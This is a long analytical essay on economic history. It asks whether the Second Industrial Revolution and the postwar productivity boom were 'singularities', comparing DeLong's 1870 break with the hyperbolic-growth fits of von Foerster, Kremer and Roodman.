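# Whether the Second Industrial Revolution and the Mid-Twentieth-Century Productivity Boom Were Singularities

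## What would count as a singularity in economic history

The Second Industrial Revolution is the cluster of inventions and industries that appeared in Western Europe and the United States between about 1870 and 1914, including cheap steel, electricity, the internal combustion engine, industrial chemistry and the telephone. The mid-century boom was a period of fast productivity growth in rich countries that ended around 1973. It began before the Second World War in the United States and after it in Western Europe and Japan. Some economists and writers hold that one of these periods, or the whole span covering both, was a "singularity", a word that most people now meet in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). If they are right, the event in those forecasts has a precedent whose size and duration historians can measure. Whether they are right depends heavily on which of the word's several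 meanings is used.

### The two periods

By 1860, steam engines, railways and cotton mills had been in use for decades. Yet in *The Contribution of Economic History to the study of Innovation and Technical Change*, the economic historian Mokyr (2008) points out that daily life had changed little for most people, apart from faster and cheaper travel, cotton clothing and the growth of some large industrial towns. He can imagine innovation petering out at that stage, leaving a world of wrought iron, gaslight and telegraphs.

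Instead, a run of inventions with few equals followed. The Bessemer converter and the Siemens-Martin furnace made steel cheap enough for rails, ships and buildings. Zénobe Gramme, a Belgian working in Paris, built the first practical electric generator in 1870, and Nikola Tesla built a motor for alternating current in 1889. Nicolaus Otto's four-stroke engine led to the cars of Daimler and Benz. Germany came to supply as much as 85 to 90 percent of the world's artificial dyes, and just before the First World War its chemists learned to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Germany was ahead in chemicals and engines, the United States built many of the great electrical systems, and most of the major breakthroughs in steel still came from Britain.

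The mid-century boom is harder to tie to a list of inventions. It had some of its own, such as antibiotics, the jet engine and television, but much of it consisted of using electric motors, trucks and synthetic materials more widely. The United States led in productivity, while Western Europe and Japan grew faster from a lower base. According to Mokyr, almost every technique developed in the first half of the twentieth century originated in the Second Industrial Revolution. He also notes that electricity was slow to raise industrial productivity. So historians looking at much the same machines will date the great change to the decades before 1914 if they go by inventions, but may date it to the decades after if they go by output per hour.

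### Where the word came from

The term "singularity" entered discussions of technology through Ulam's (1958) obituary of von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalls a conversation between the two mathematicians about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because it becomes infinite. Ulam does not say when the conversation took place or who chose the term, and Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, knows of no other source for the attribution to von Neumann.

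The present meaning owes more to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He called that event the singularity because existing models of the future would fail there. He quoted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

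Neither the Second Industrial Revolution nor the mid-twentieth-century productivity boom was a singularity by Vinge's definition, because neither produced a superhuman mind. Either could still be one in the older, looser sense. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counts nine meanings in the literature and criticizes writers for conflating them. Several concern growth or upheaval in general and could apply to any century. Three senses are enough for economic history: a blow-up, a growth break and a transformation.

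### Blow-up: growth that runs to infinity

In the blow-up sense, a singularity is accelerating growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if it continued. Exponential growth, or growth at a constant percentage rate, never does this. At 2 percent a year, output keeps doubling about every 35 years. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the size of the quantity, so each doubling is quicker than the last. If the first doubling takes 32 years, the next 16, then 8 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within 64 years.

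| Years elapsed | Output at a steady 2 percent | Output on the hyperbolic path | Yearly growth rate on the hyperbolic path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 32 | 1.9 | 2 | 3.1% |
| 48 | 2.6 | 4 | 6.3% |
| 56 | 3.0 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 60 | 3.3 | 16 | 25% |
| 62 | 3.4 | 32 | 50% |
| 64 | 3.6 | infinite | infinite |

For the first 32 years, the two paths are almost impossible to tell apart by size alone. Arguments about hyperbolic growth therefore rely on very long records, and the quality of those records matters a great deal.

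Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give a simple equation with this property. Let A be the stock of useful ideas, and let it grow over time according to

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of A^φ. If φ is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If φ is negative, growth slows as ideas accumulate, perhaps because the easy ones are found first. If φ is positive, the growth rate rises with A, and A passes every finite value by the date 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting stock. A₀^φ is the starting growth rate, so an economy that starts at 2 percent a year reaches this date after 50 years if φ is 1, and after 500 years if φ is 0.1. A modest error in φ can therefore change the date greatly.

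In a milder case, which Aghion, Jones and Jones call a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In their "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, and only this is a blow-up in the strict sense.

A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg sets out, is one widely quoted explanation for why a real economy would follow such a curve. In the model, income per head stays at subsistence, so better technology leads to a larger population. More people have more ideas, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, so a population twice as large grows at twice the rate, which is the pattern in the table.

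A singularity in economic history must mean that growth followed a hyperbola over many doublings and left it near the date at which the curve runs to infinity, since nothing has ever actually become infinite. Sandberg quotes the view that mathematical singularities are idealizations that in practice foreshadow an abrupt change of regime. Evidence for a singularity would be a growth rate that kept rising as the economy grew, followed by a clear break from that pattern. Doubling times that stayed level, or that shortened once and then settled, would be evidence against it.

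### Growth break and transformation

In the growth-break sense, a singularity is a lasting jump from one growth rate to a much higher one within a short time. The economist Robin Hanson uses the word this way in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where the standard example is the Industrial Revolution, when the doubling time of output fell from about 900 years to about 15. This sense doesn't require growth to become infinite, and growth may be perfectly steady after the jump. Nordhaus uses the word in an intermediate sense, for a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply and the pace of improvement keeps increasing.

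The natural evidence for a singularity is a trend break, a date at which a statistical test finds that the average growth rate of a series changed. The new rate also has to last and be much higher than the old one. A country that moved from 1.5 to 2 percent a year could show a statistically solid break that nobody would call a singularity. The Industrial Revolution sets a far more demanding standard. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models by Trammell and Korinek, says in one version that the global growth rate rose from near zero to something over 2 percent a year. The claim of a singularity would be refuted if growth later sank back to its old rate, or if it rose so gradually that no date stood out.

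Whether growth appears to accelerate can depend on whether one measures a single country or the world. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) plots output per person in the United States since 1820 on a logarithmic scale and shows a roughly straight line, which means constant exponential growth. The same plot for the world since 1500 curves upward. Both plots are correct. Countries industrialized at different times, and their separate jumps can add up to what looks like one smooth global acceleration. A rising world growth rate is therefore weaker evidence for hyperbolic growth than it seems, unless something like Kremer's mechanism was also at work.

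In the transformation sense, a singularity is a change in human life so large that people living before it could not have forecast life after it. This definition does not depend on growth rates, and it is the closest of the three to Ulam's sentence. Relevant evidence includes how people ate, travelled, worked and died before and after the change, and what informed people at the time expected. Mokyr reports, for instance, that infant mortality in the West fell by about half between 1870 and 1914. Roughly correct forecasts made before the change would be evidence against a singularity in this sense, as would daily routines that changed little. The threshold is vague, because almost any fifty years since 1800 brought changes that surprised somebody. It is more useful to compare a period with other half-centuries, though that still requires judgment.

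### Levels and rates

Much of the disagreement over the two periods depends on a distinction between three things that can happen to an economy. An economy with an output of 100, growing at 1 percent a year, reaches about 270 after a century if nothing disturbs it.

Suppose an economy has an output of 100 and grows at 1 percent a year. If new machines raise its output by an extra half over ten years and growth then returns to 1 percent, output is about 406 after a century. This is a jump in the level of output, because the growth rate rises only temporarily. If the growth rate instead jumps to 2 percent and stays there, output reaches about 724. If it rises steadily by 0.02 percentage points a year, from 1 percent to 3 percent, output reaches a little over 700. The last two economies end up about equally rich, but one is growing at 2 percent, and the other is growing at 3 percent and still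 speeding up.

A growth break requires a jump in the growth rate. A blow-up requires the growth rate to keep rising, and to rise fast. The creeping economy above never blows up, because its growth rate rises by the same fraction of a percentage point each year and so is always finite. A jump in the level meets neither definition, though it may well transform how people live.

While a jump in the level is under way, it looks exactly like a jump in the growth rate. The first economy grows at about 5 percent a year during its ten years of new machines, and anyone who stopped measuring in year ten would report a large break. Electrification, motor transport and related technologies took more like a century to spread through the rich countries, so the same mistake could last for generations. Sandberg's list includes a meaning that fits this case, in which growth follows an S-shaped curve and the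 singularity is the inflexion point where it stops speeding up and starts slowing down.

### Measuring productivity

Total output is a poor guide to technical change, because it also rises when a country has more workers, longer hours or more machines. Labor productivity, which is output per hour worked, removes the effect of added hours. Total factor productivity (TFP) goes further and measures output per combined unit of labor and capital, where capital means machines, buildings and other equipment. Economists estimate its growth with a method called growth accounting:

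growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labor + growth of TFP

The weight α is capital's share of national income, and 1 − α is workers' share. The shares serve as weights because in a competitive market each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, so its share measures how strongly output responds to changes in that input.

For example, suppose output grows by 4 percent in a year, capital by 5 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, and that capital receives 30 percent of income and labor the other 70 percent. Capital then accounts for 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points of the growth, and labor for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. The remaining 1.8 points are TFP growth. Labor productivity grows by 4 − 1 = 3 percent, of which 1.8 points come from TFP and 1.2 from growth in capital per hour worked.

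The split matters because capital alone cannot sustain growth in standard models. Each additional machine per worker adds less than the one before, and as Trammell and Korinek explain, growth in output per head then fades unless technology improves. Of two booms with the same output growth, one may come mostly from investment that will run into diminishing returns, and the other from better methods. But TFP is an imperfect measure of better methods, because economists compute it as the residual after subtracting everything they have measured, so it includes whatever they measured badly. If better schooling makes an hour of work more valuable and the statistician counts only hours, the gain shows up as TFP. A trend break in TFP may therefore reflect either a burst of invention or a change in something economists did not measure.

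### The rival views

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) holds that the singularity was the long nineteenth century and was over by the end of 1918. The economist Brad DeLong dates the start of a new stage of history to 1870. The physicist Heinz von Foerster's 1960 hyperbolic fit to world population is the starting point for the view that growth accelerated over one long period and stopped accelerating in the middle of the twentieth century. Hanson sees a short series of growth modes, separated by rapid transitions. In each mode, the world economy grows at one typical rate for a long period. Robert Gordon, an economist of American growth, sees one large wave of productivity growth that came from the inventions of the late nineteenth century and had largely passed by the early 1970s.

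## The case that the break came in the late nineteenth century

In a short blog post, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the long nineteenth century already had six features that people expect of a future singularity. Technology grew exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses failed to forecast it far ahead. Human life changed in a massive and disorienting way, down to people's ecology, mentality and social organization. The old constraints of space and time disappeared. People embraced a fusion of humanity with machines. The self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy emerged, which Shalizi describes as "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control". Those systems relentlessly drew in more and more of the world.

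The market and the bureaucracy are the most interesting entries because they take the place of the superhuman mind in Vinge's account. Shalizi grants that they are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", but they calculate without pause, and no person is in charge of them. If we accept the substitution, we can say that something larger than human minds has been running human affairs for over a century. This argument will not persuade anyone who, like Vinge, considers superhuman intelligence essential to a singularity.

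Shalizi, who calls the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", uses "singularity" in the transformation sense. The post gives no growth rates for before and after, so it is not evidence for or against a blow-up or a growth break. It also offers no test that other periods would fail. The fifty years after 1918 brought air travel, television, nuclear weapons and far larger bureaucracies, and would pass most of the six tests too. The list therefore better supports the claim that a singularity has happened than the claim that it was over by the end of 1918.

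In *Singularity or Aberration?*, Musgrave and Nexon (2013) suggest that the nineteenth century may have been a singularity, in which industrial takeoff permanently changed how politics, culture and economics relate to each other, or an aberration, in which Western Europe and its offshoots temporarily displaced the world's usual centers of power. A checklist can't settle which it was, since that depends on how big the change was and whether it lasted.

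Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, endorses Shalizi's idea in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013). He dates the singularity to 1776–1914 and divides history since 1750 into a stage that opened up the possibilities and a stage, from 1870, that set the patterns. His book *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022) puts nearly all the emphasis on 1870.

### An index of useful ideas

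DeLong wants to measure the world's stock of useful ideas about manipulating nature and organizing people, counting only ideas that people have actually put to use. DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, defines the index as

H = y × √N

where y is average world income per head and N is world population. The growth rate of H is then roughly the growth rate of income per head plus half the growth rate of population.

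A measure of progress has to include population, because income per head misses most of the progress made before 1800. When better rice or a better plow fed more people at the same standard of living, people clearly knew more than before, but income per head did not rise. On DeLong's index, the stock of ideas doubles when population quadruples and income per head stays the same.

The half weight on population is a compromise. A weight of one would make the index equal to world product, which assumes that additional people contribute nothing by their own work. A weight of zero would make it equal to income per head, which assumes that additional people can always find land and minerals as good as everyone else's. The Overshoot's *"Slouching Towards Utopia" and "The Long 20th Century"*, a review of the book, describes the square root as a midpoint between two unreasonable claims. DeLong is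 not firmly committed to it, but asks whether anyone has a better idea.

In growth accounting, if output comes from labor and a fixed stock of natural resources, the right weight on population is the share of income that goes to the owners of those resources. A weight of one half may be about right for a farming economy, but it is surely too high for an economy of factories and offices, so using it throughout probably overstates productivity growth after 1870.

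By DeLong's figures, H grew by 0.17 percent a year from 1500 to 1770, by 0.33 percent from 1770 to 1870, and by at least 2.1 percent after that. The same page also gives 0.45 percent as the rate before 1870, which is the figure in the book. The growth rate therefore rose either a little under fivefold or more than sixfold, depending on which pre-1870 figure one uses. With the book's figures, the doubling time of H fell from about 150 years to about 33.

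The post-1870 figure is calculated from income and population. In *Slouching Tweetstorm*, a commentary on the book's introduction, DeLong guesses that average income in 2010 was 8.8 times its 1870 level and that population was six times as large. Multiplying 8.8 by the square root of six (about 2.45) gives about 21.5. Over 140 years, that is growth of 2.2 percent a year, close to DeLong's 2.1.

### How much depends on the weight

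In *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress*, a 2022 interview for Tyler Cowen's *Conversations with Tyler*, DeLong does the same calculation for 1870 to 1913 alone. World income per head grew by about 1.3 percent a year, and population grew by 0.8 percent a year according to Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), the standard source for long-run world output. Adding half of population growth to income growth gives a growth rate for H of 1.7 percent a year, which DeLong puts at four times the average of the preceding century.

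For readers who object to the square root, the table repeats the calculation with another weight, using Maddison's estimates of world population and output. Growth rates are in percent a year, with a second decimal only so that readers can check the ratios.

| Period | Weight 0 (income per head) | Weight ½ (DeLong's index) | Weight 1 (world product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
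| 1820–1870 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 2.11 |
| 1913–1950 | 0.88 | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.91 | 3.90 | 4.90 |
| 1973–2001 | 1.41 | 2.23 | 3.05 |

The growth rate for 1870 to 1913 is 1.3, 1.7 or 2.1 percent, depending on the weight. The choice of weight hardly alters the size of the jump at 1870, because it changes the rates before and after by about the same proportion. In every column, the rate after 1870 is 2.3 to 2.5 times the rate before.

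The weight matters much more to whether 1870 was special. At a weight of zero, growth rose more than sevenfold around 1820 and by a smaller factor around 1870. At DeLong's weight of a half, it rose by about the same factor both times. The 1870 increase is clearly larger in proportion only at full weight. In percentage points, however, the 1870 increase is larger at every weight, which supports DeLong.

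None of these ratios reaches four. The main reason is that DeLong compares 1870–1913 with the whole century before it, and growth was slow in the first half of that century. Compared with 1820–1870, the late nineteenth century looks less like a sudden departure.

### Why 1870

*The Hinge of Human History* (DeLong 2023) also offers evidence that doesn't depend on the index. It quotes John Stuart Mill, the leading economist of the day, who thought it "questionable" whether all the mechanical inventions so far had lightened anyone's daily toil. Mill wrote this in a book in the 1840s, revised much of the book over the next two decades, and kept the sentence in the 1871 edition. Wage records partly support him. According to a study of several cities by Robert Allen and colleagues, working-class real wages in Amsterdam, Milan and Beijing were substantially lower in 1870 than in the early eighteenth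 century, and in London they were perhaps slightly above their 1730 level. The English figures are disputed, though. Gregory Clark estimates that English real wages in the 1860s were about 50% higher than a century earlier.

In a Financial Advisor article, DeLong considers other turning points in economic history, such as 1450 for the printing press and 1770 for the Industrial Revolution. He prefers 1870 because three institutions took shape around then: the industrial research laboratory, the modern corporation, and a global economy built on cheap transport and open trade. In his account, earlier inventors like Newcomen in steam and Arkwright in textiles each worked in one narrow line of business. Laboratories such as Edison's made invention itself a business. Corporations could then turn the results into products on a large scale, and trade carried them around the world.

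The argument also has to show that growth would not have continued at its old pace, or sped up, without any of the three. DeLong told Cowen he was about 70 percent sure that growth would have faded. He attributes a third of the world's growth of half a percent a year between 1770 and 1870 to coal that lay close to the surface in northwest Europe, and another third to the concentration of manufacturing in the places that did it best. By 1870 the cheapest coal was nearly gone and the concentration had largely happened. That leaves about a sixth of a percent a year from invention. With population growth counted at half weight, a rate of a third of a percent a year would cancel that gain, and incomes would stop rising. DeLong imagines the result as a "steampunk" world of five billion people with roughly the technology of 1895.

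If that is right, the underlying jump after 1870 was about tenfold. But the division into thirds is as rough as the other estimates here, and the book shows little of how the three institutions worked. The Overshoot accepts the break at 1870 but says the book contains surprisingly little about research laboratories or corporations. The institutions' dates are also loose. Edison opened his laboratory at Menlo Park in 1876, and General Electric founded its research laboratory in 1900. Institutions that spread over several decades would be more likely to produce a gradual rise than a sharp break.

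In *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, DeLong estimates that in each thirty-year period since 1870, about a fifth of the economy has quintupled its productivity while the other four fifths have gained about 25 percent. Average productivity therefore doubles every thirty years (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2). The fast-growing fifth is a different, though overlapping, part of the economy each time: applied science, then mass production, then global supply chains. Before 1870, he thinks, the leading sectors in Britain and North America took a century to quintuple their productivity.

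The calculation assumes that the fast fifth keeps its weight while its products get cheaper. If each part of the economy instead keeps its share of spending, which is closer to how growth accounting works, the average gain over thirty years is about 65 percent, or 1.7 percent a year, compared with 2.3 percent for a doubling. A commenter objected that the last thirty years do not fit anyway, because computing has improved far faster than 5 percent a year while much else, especially transport, has barely improved.

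If the pattern is nonetheless roughly right, every generation since 1870 has seen a large part of working life overturned while the average growth rate stayed about level. That would be a growth break followed by exponential growth, which is quite different from a blow-up.

### A break or a slope

Cowen called the statistics for the late nineteenth century highly fragmentary, and DeLong agreed. According to Maddison, only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War, and none of these estimates suited his purpose. Later scholars reconstructed nearly all the prewar figures. The record for most of Asia before 1913 consists of a few benchmark years, and Maddison gives no annual figures for Africa before 1950.

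A modest error in the estimate for one of those benchmark years would substantially change the jump in H. If world output in 1870 was 10 percent higher than Maddison's estimate, growth was faster before that date and slower after it, and H jumps by a factor of 1.6 rather than 2.3. If output was 10 percent lower, the factor is nearly 4.

DeLong calls his estimate of H a "very crude personal guess" and quotes John Maynard Keynes's warning against "mock precision" in comparing outputs across time. He answers, "Keynes was right. I know he was right. I do it anyway." In *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, DeLong (2026) still teaches graduate students from the figures and calls them guesses.

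The ancient figures are the weakest. Book and Sword's *Flipping the Narrative in "Slouching Towards Utopia"*, a historian's critique, points out that estimates of the population of central Mexico in 1492 range from 2.2 million to 52 million. The historian also thinks that wages and populations before the nineteenth century rose and fell in cycles, with no slow upward trend in living standards to measure. These objections are a serious problem for DeLong's Bronze Age growth rates, but much less of a problem for the break at 1870, which rests on roughly the century on either side. The same critic agrees that the joint rise of health, wealth and population after about 1870 was new.

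The harder problem is that even perfectly accurate averages over long periods cannot show a break. Suppose the growth rate of H was 0.2 percent in 1820 and rose steadily by about a fiftieth of a percentage point a year, to a little over 2 percent in 1913. The averages for 1820–1870 and 1870–1913 would then be 0.7 and 1.7 percent, as in the table, even though the growth rate did not jump in 1870. That year stands out partly because two of Maddison's periods meet there. DeLong writes that the rate jumped "more or less discontinuously", but the world data are too coarse to distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual rise.

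Growth after 1913 doesn't settle the question either. If H grew by 1.7 percent a year up to 1913 and by 2.1 percent a year over the whole span to 2010, it must have grown by about 2.3 percent a year after 1913. A single break followed by steady growth wouldn't produce that increase. A gradual rise would, but the path should then be fairly smooth, and instead growth fell between 1913 and 1950, nearly tripled in the next quarter-century, and dropped again. Two world wars and a depression could have pushed growth below its path on either account. The largest jump, by ratio or by percentage points, comes at 1950 in most columns of the table and at 1870 in none.

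### Where the era ends

Ryan Avent, an economics writer, accepts that a break came in 1870 but disputes DeLong's interpretation of the next 140 years. In *The two twentieth centuries*, he divides the period into two eras, one from 1870 to the 1970s and one since. In the first, economies grew rich by adding ever more energy and materials to each worker's effort, inside large factories that sold to mass markets. By the 1970s, many of the era's key inventions had matured, the oil shocks had changed attitudes to energy use, and poorer countries were competing for the same manufacturing work. Computing was growing, but its economics were different because information costs almost nothing to copy. Avent suspects that rich countries have been living in something like DeLong's steampunk world ever since, waiting for a transition between technologies that never quite happened.

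The break of 1870 was a singularity in the growth-break sense only if the new growth rate lasted. If the fast growth ended after a century, it looks more like the start of a long wave.

The best reply is that DeLong and Avent are measuring different things. DeLong's index covers ideas in use anywhere in the world, and on that measure growth from 1973 to 2001 was 2.2 percent a year, slower than in the preceding boom but still faster than in 1870–1913. Much of the later growth came from countries adopting methods that others already had. In Maddison's estimates, total output grew by 6.7 percent a year in China and 5.1 percent in India over those years, while growth in Western Europe fell from 4.8 percent in the boom to 2.2 percent. Avent is concerned with the rich countries at the frontier, where growth did slow. The Overshoot makes the opposite objection and doubts that DeLong's era ended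 in 2010, since an observer in the 1930s could have wrongly declared it over on similar evidence.

In the interview, Cowen also asked why the fifty years after 1870 seem to have changed everything, and the last fifty so much less, if recent growth was not far from its earlier rates. DeLong answered that some gains can happen only once. A society goes only once from losing half its babies before the age of five to losing almost none, or from spending hours a day thinking about hunger to not thinking about it. Rich countries made most of these gains in the half-century after 1870. I find this the most persuasive part of the case, though it supports a different conclusion than the index does.

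### The charge of technological determinism

Scholars of science and technology studies, who examine how societies shape technology, object to DeLong's overall treatment of it. Merchant (2024), in *Science, Technology, and Utopia*, calls the index "a totally made-up metric" and accuses DeLong's book of technological determinism, the belief that technology advances by its own logic and determines how society changes. Merchant argues that the book presents technology as accumulating in the background and making everyone richer. DeLong never asks what led people to invest more in productive technology around 1870, and Merchant suggests the abolition of slavery in the United States as one possible cause. DeLong also writes little about machines that people designed to gain power over others.

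Some of DeLong's own writing supports his critics. *Afterthoughts on Slouching Towards Utopia* (DeLong 2023), a set of lecture slides, opens with Dylan Riley's remark that the book is the last orthodox work of late-nineteenth-century Marxism, a school famous for deriving politics and culture from the means of production. In *Response to Comments on Slouching Towards Utopia* (DeLong 2024), he concedes that technology in the book is a "deus ex machina" that comes down from above and doubles human productive potential every generation. He admits that he gives no sense of how people chose which technologies to develop or who would bear the burdens, but maintains that his story is the "least-false" one available for 1870 to 2010.

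There is a stronger defense against Merchant's charge of determinism than that concession. In *Power and Organization in the Making of the Long Twentieth Century*, a Marxist critique that accepts the 1870 break, Eidlin (2024) points out that laboratories, corporations and globalization are all new ways of organizing people, and adds that modern nation-states had to hold the arrangement together. DeLong also doubts that the three were bound to appear. He follows the business historian Alfred Chandler, who traced the modern corporation and its laboratories to particular accidents in the United States after the Civil War, and notes that nothing similar developed in Britain or France. His account is hardly determinist about the origins of the break, since it might easily not have happened. Merchant's charge does hold for what comes afterwards, when the index climbs by 2 percent a year for 140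 years and the book does little to explain why.

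## The case for one long acceleration or a few growth modes

DeLong finds his break by comparing the century before 1870 with the century or so after it. The period after 1870 looks much less unusual in a ten-thousand-year record. Some writers see a single acceleration in that record, which ran through both the Second Industrial Revolution and the mid-century boom and stopped around 1960. Others see a few steady growth rates with transitions between them, so their answer to the singularity question depends heavily on how many transitions there were.

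### Von Foerster's equation

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. With the numbers rounded, it was

N = 180 billion / (2026.87 − t)

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero on 13 November 2026, and N becomes infinite. They called the paper "Doomsday". Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive.

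On this curve, the population growth rate equals one divided by the number of years left before the singularity, which gives 1.7 percent in 1968 and about 15 percent in 2020. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that has studied long-run growth, the actual rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. For a few years after the paper came out, the population grew even faster than the equation predicted, but growth then slowed while the predicted rate kept rising.

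Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, explains the serious reasoning behind the curve. If two villages each grow by 1 percent a year, together they also grow by 1 percent a year, whether or not the villagers ever meet. Exponential growth therefore needs no contact between people. But people do compete for land, which slows growth, and copy each other's innovations, which speeds it up. If copying has the larger effect, a larger population should grow faster.

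### Kremer's loop

Michael Kremer's loop from people to ideas to food to more people gave this reasoning an economic basis in 1993. Suppose that output is

Y = A × N^a

where A is the level of technology and N is population. The exponent a is below 1 because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per head is then A / N^(1−a). Under a Malthusian ceiling, the limit on population set by food and other resources, output per head stays at subsistence, and N^(1−a) has to rise in step with A. If a is one half, methods that are 10 percent better feed 21 percent more people at the same standard of living.

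Kremer also assumes that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea and that everyone can use it, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate. He tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman cites two of Kremer's estimates of how strongly growth depended on population, 1.03 and 1.22, where 1 means that the growth rate was exactly proportional to population.

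The loop is plausible for farmers living at subsistence. It fits the years from 1870 to 1973 less well, because most of the growth in world output in that period raised incomes rather than population. For the loop to continue, a richer economy has to produce more ideas in some other way, for instance by paying for more research. That assumption is reasonable, but the mechanism is different from Kremer's.

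### Roodman's equation and the blow-up date

Roodman, who wrote his paper while working at Open Philanthropy, uses world product instead of population, on the grounds that it is a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. Leaving out random shocks and a small term for depreciation, his equation is

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Here Y is world product, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. In von Foerster's curve, B is 1. Any value of B above zero makes Y reach infinity at a finite date, as with φ in the equation of Aghion, Jones and Jones.

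To find that date, write the equation as dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B) and follow Y^(−B) instead of Y. By the chain rule, Y^(−B) changes at the rate

−B × Y^(−B−1) × dY/dt = −B × s

which is constant. So Y^(−B) falls in a straight line from its present value Y₀^(−B), and when it reaches zero, Y is infinite. The time this takes is

Y₀^(−B) / (B × s) = 1 / (B × s × Y₀^B) = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means each doubling of the economy takes about two thirds as long as the one before. If the economy is growing 2 percent a year, the blow-up is 1 / (0.55 × 0.02), or about 91, years away. At 5 percent, it is about 36 years away.

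To estimate B, Roodman built a series for world product that begins in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. His full model adds random shocks, so it generates a range of possible histories, including, in his example, some in which somebody invents the wheel a thousand years early. Starting from 2019, the median date for the blow-up was 2047, and the chance that it would never happen was about 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make the blow-up merely possible.

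That date is earlier than the recent growth of the world economy suggests. By the formula above, a blow-up 28 years after 2019 requires current growth of about 6.5 percent a year. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year, and at that rate the formula gives a date near 2070. The fitted curve implies a growth rate well above the actual one for an economy of the present size, so the 2047 date depends on growth returning to that curve.

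### The end of the acceleration

Open Philanthropy plots Roodman's series with both axes scaled so that a hyperbola becomes a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle ripples". On this view, growth was faster in 1900 than in 1800, and faster again in 1960, because the economy was larger each time, so neither the Second Industrial Revolution nor the mid-century boom was a break from the trend.

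The event to explain is then the end of the acceleration. Scott Alexander, a blogger, dates it to around 1960, when the doubling time of world product stopped falling. He thinks the Industrial Revolution left the overall path of output unchanged and altered only how growth was used. Once output grew faster than families could, the surplus went into higher incomes. Machines then took over much of the work that extra people would once have done, but they didn't come up with new ideas as people would have. When birth rates fell as well, higher output no longer led to more people and, through them, more ideas. Alexander thinks the world was heading towards a singularity and missed it, though AI might put it back on course.

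His chart needs some caution because it plots time as years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the last few decades and compresses the earlier millennia. With a later reference year, the points after 1960 would be closer together and depart less from the line. But the slowdown does not depend on the chart. In Maddison's estimates, the growth rate of world product fell after 1973, whereas hyperbolic growth would have required it to keep rising.

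American income per head, however, has grown at a steady rate of about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, according to Roodman. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* puts growth at the technological frontier at about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Much of the world's acceleration before 1960 must therefore have come from population growth and from other countries starting to industrialize. If so, the acceleration that ended around 1960 was not in the progress of the most advanced countries, which had been growing steadily for some time.

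### Two later fits

Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted von Foerster's curve using population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and got almost the same date for the singularity, 2030. But his hyperbola fits the data only from about 1700. Before 3000 BC, he finds exponential growth with a doubling time of roughly 1,900 years. Growth then gradually accelerated along a curve that would have reached infinity only in 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled relative to that curve, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If the older curve had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today.

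This weakens the case for a single acceleration, because it puts a large break in the middle. It also leaves only a short period for the hyperbola to fit. World population grew about tenfold between 1700 and 2000, which is little more than three doublings, and many curves can look hyperbolic over that range. But Yakovenko's single curve covers the whole period from 1700 to 2000, so it doesn't support a new break in 1870 either.

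Yakovenko says population left the hyperbola after 2000, decades later than Alexander's date, mainly because he looks at population size rather than its growth rate. The growth rate had been falling since 1968, but population took decades to drop visibly below the curve. He expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. That peak already looks too low, since his own figure for 2023 is 8.06 billion, and growth of 0.9 percent a year would have carried the total past 8.23 billion in 2025.

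Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, makes the strongest claim, that world output shows no takeoff at any time. He plots one divided by output, which falls in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic with B equal to 1. He finds such a line from AD 1000 to 1955. If extended, it would reach zero in 1972, which implies infinite output, but after 1955 output grew more slowly than the line requires. He concludes that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth.

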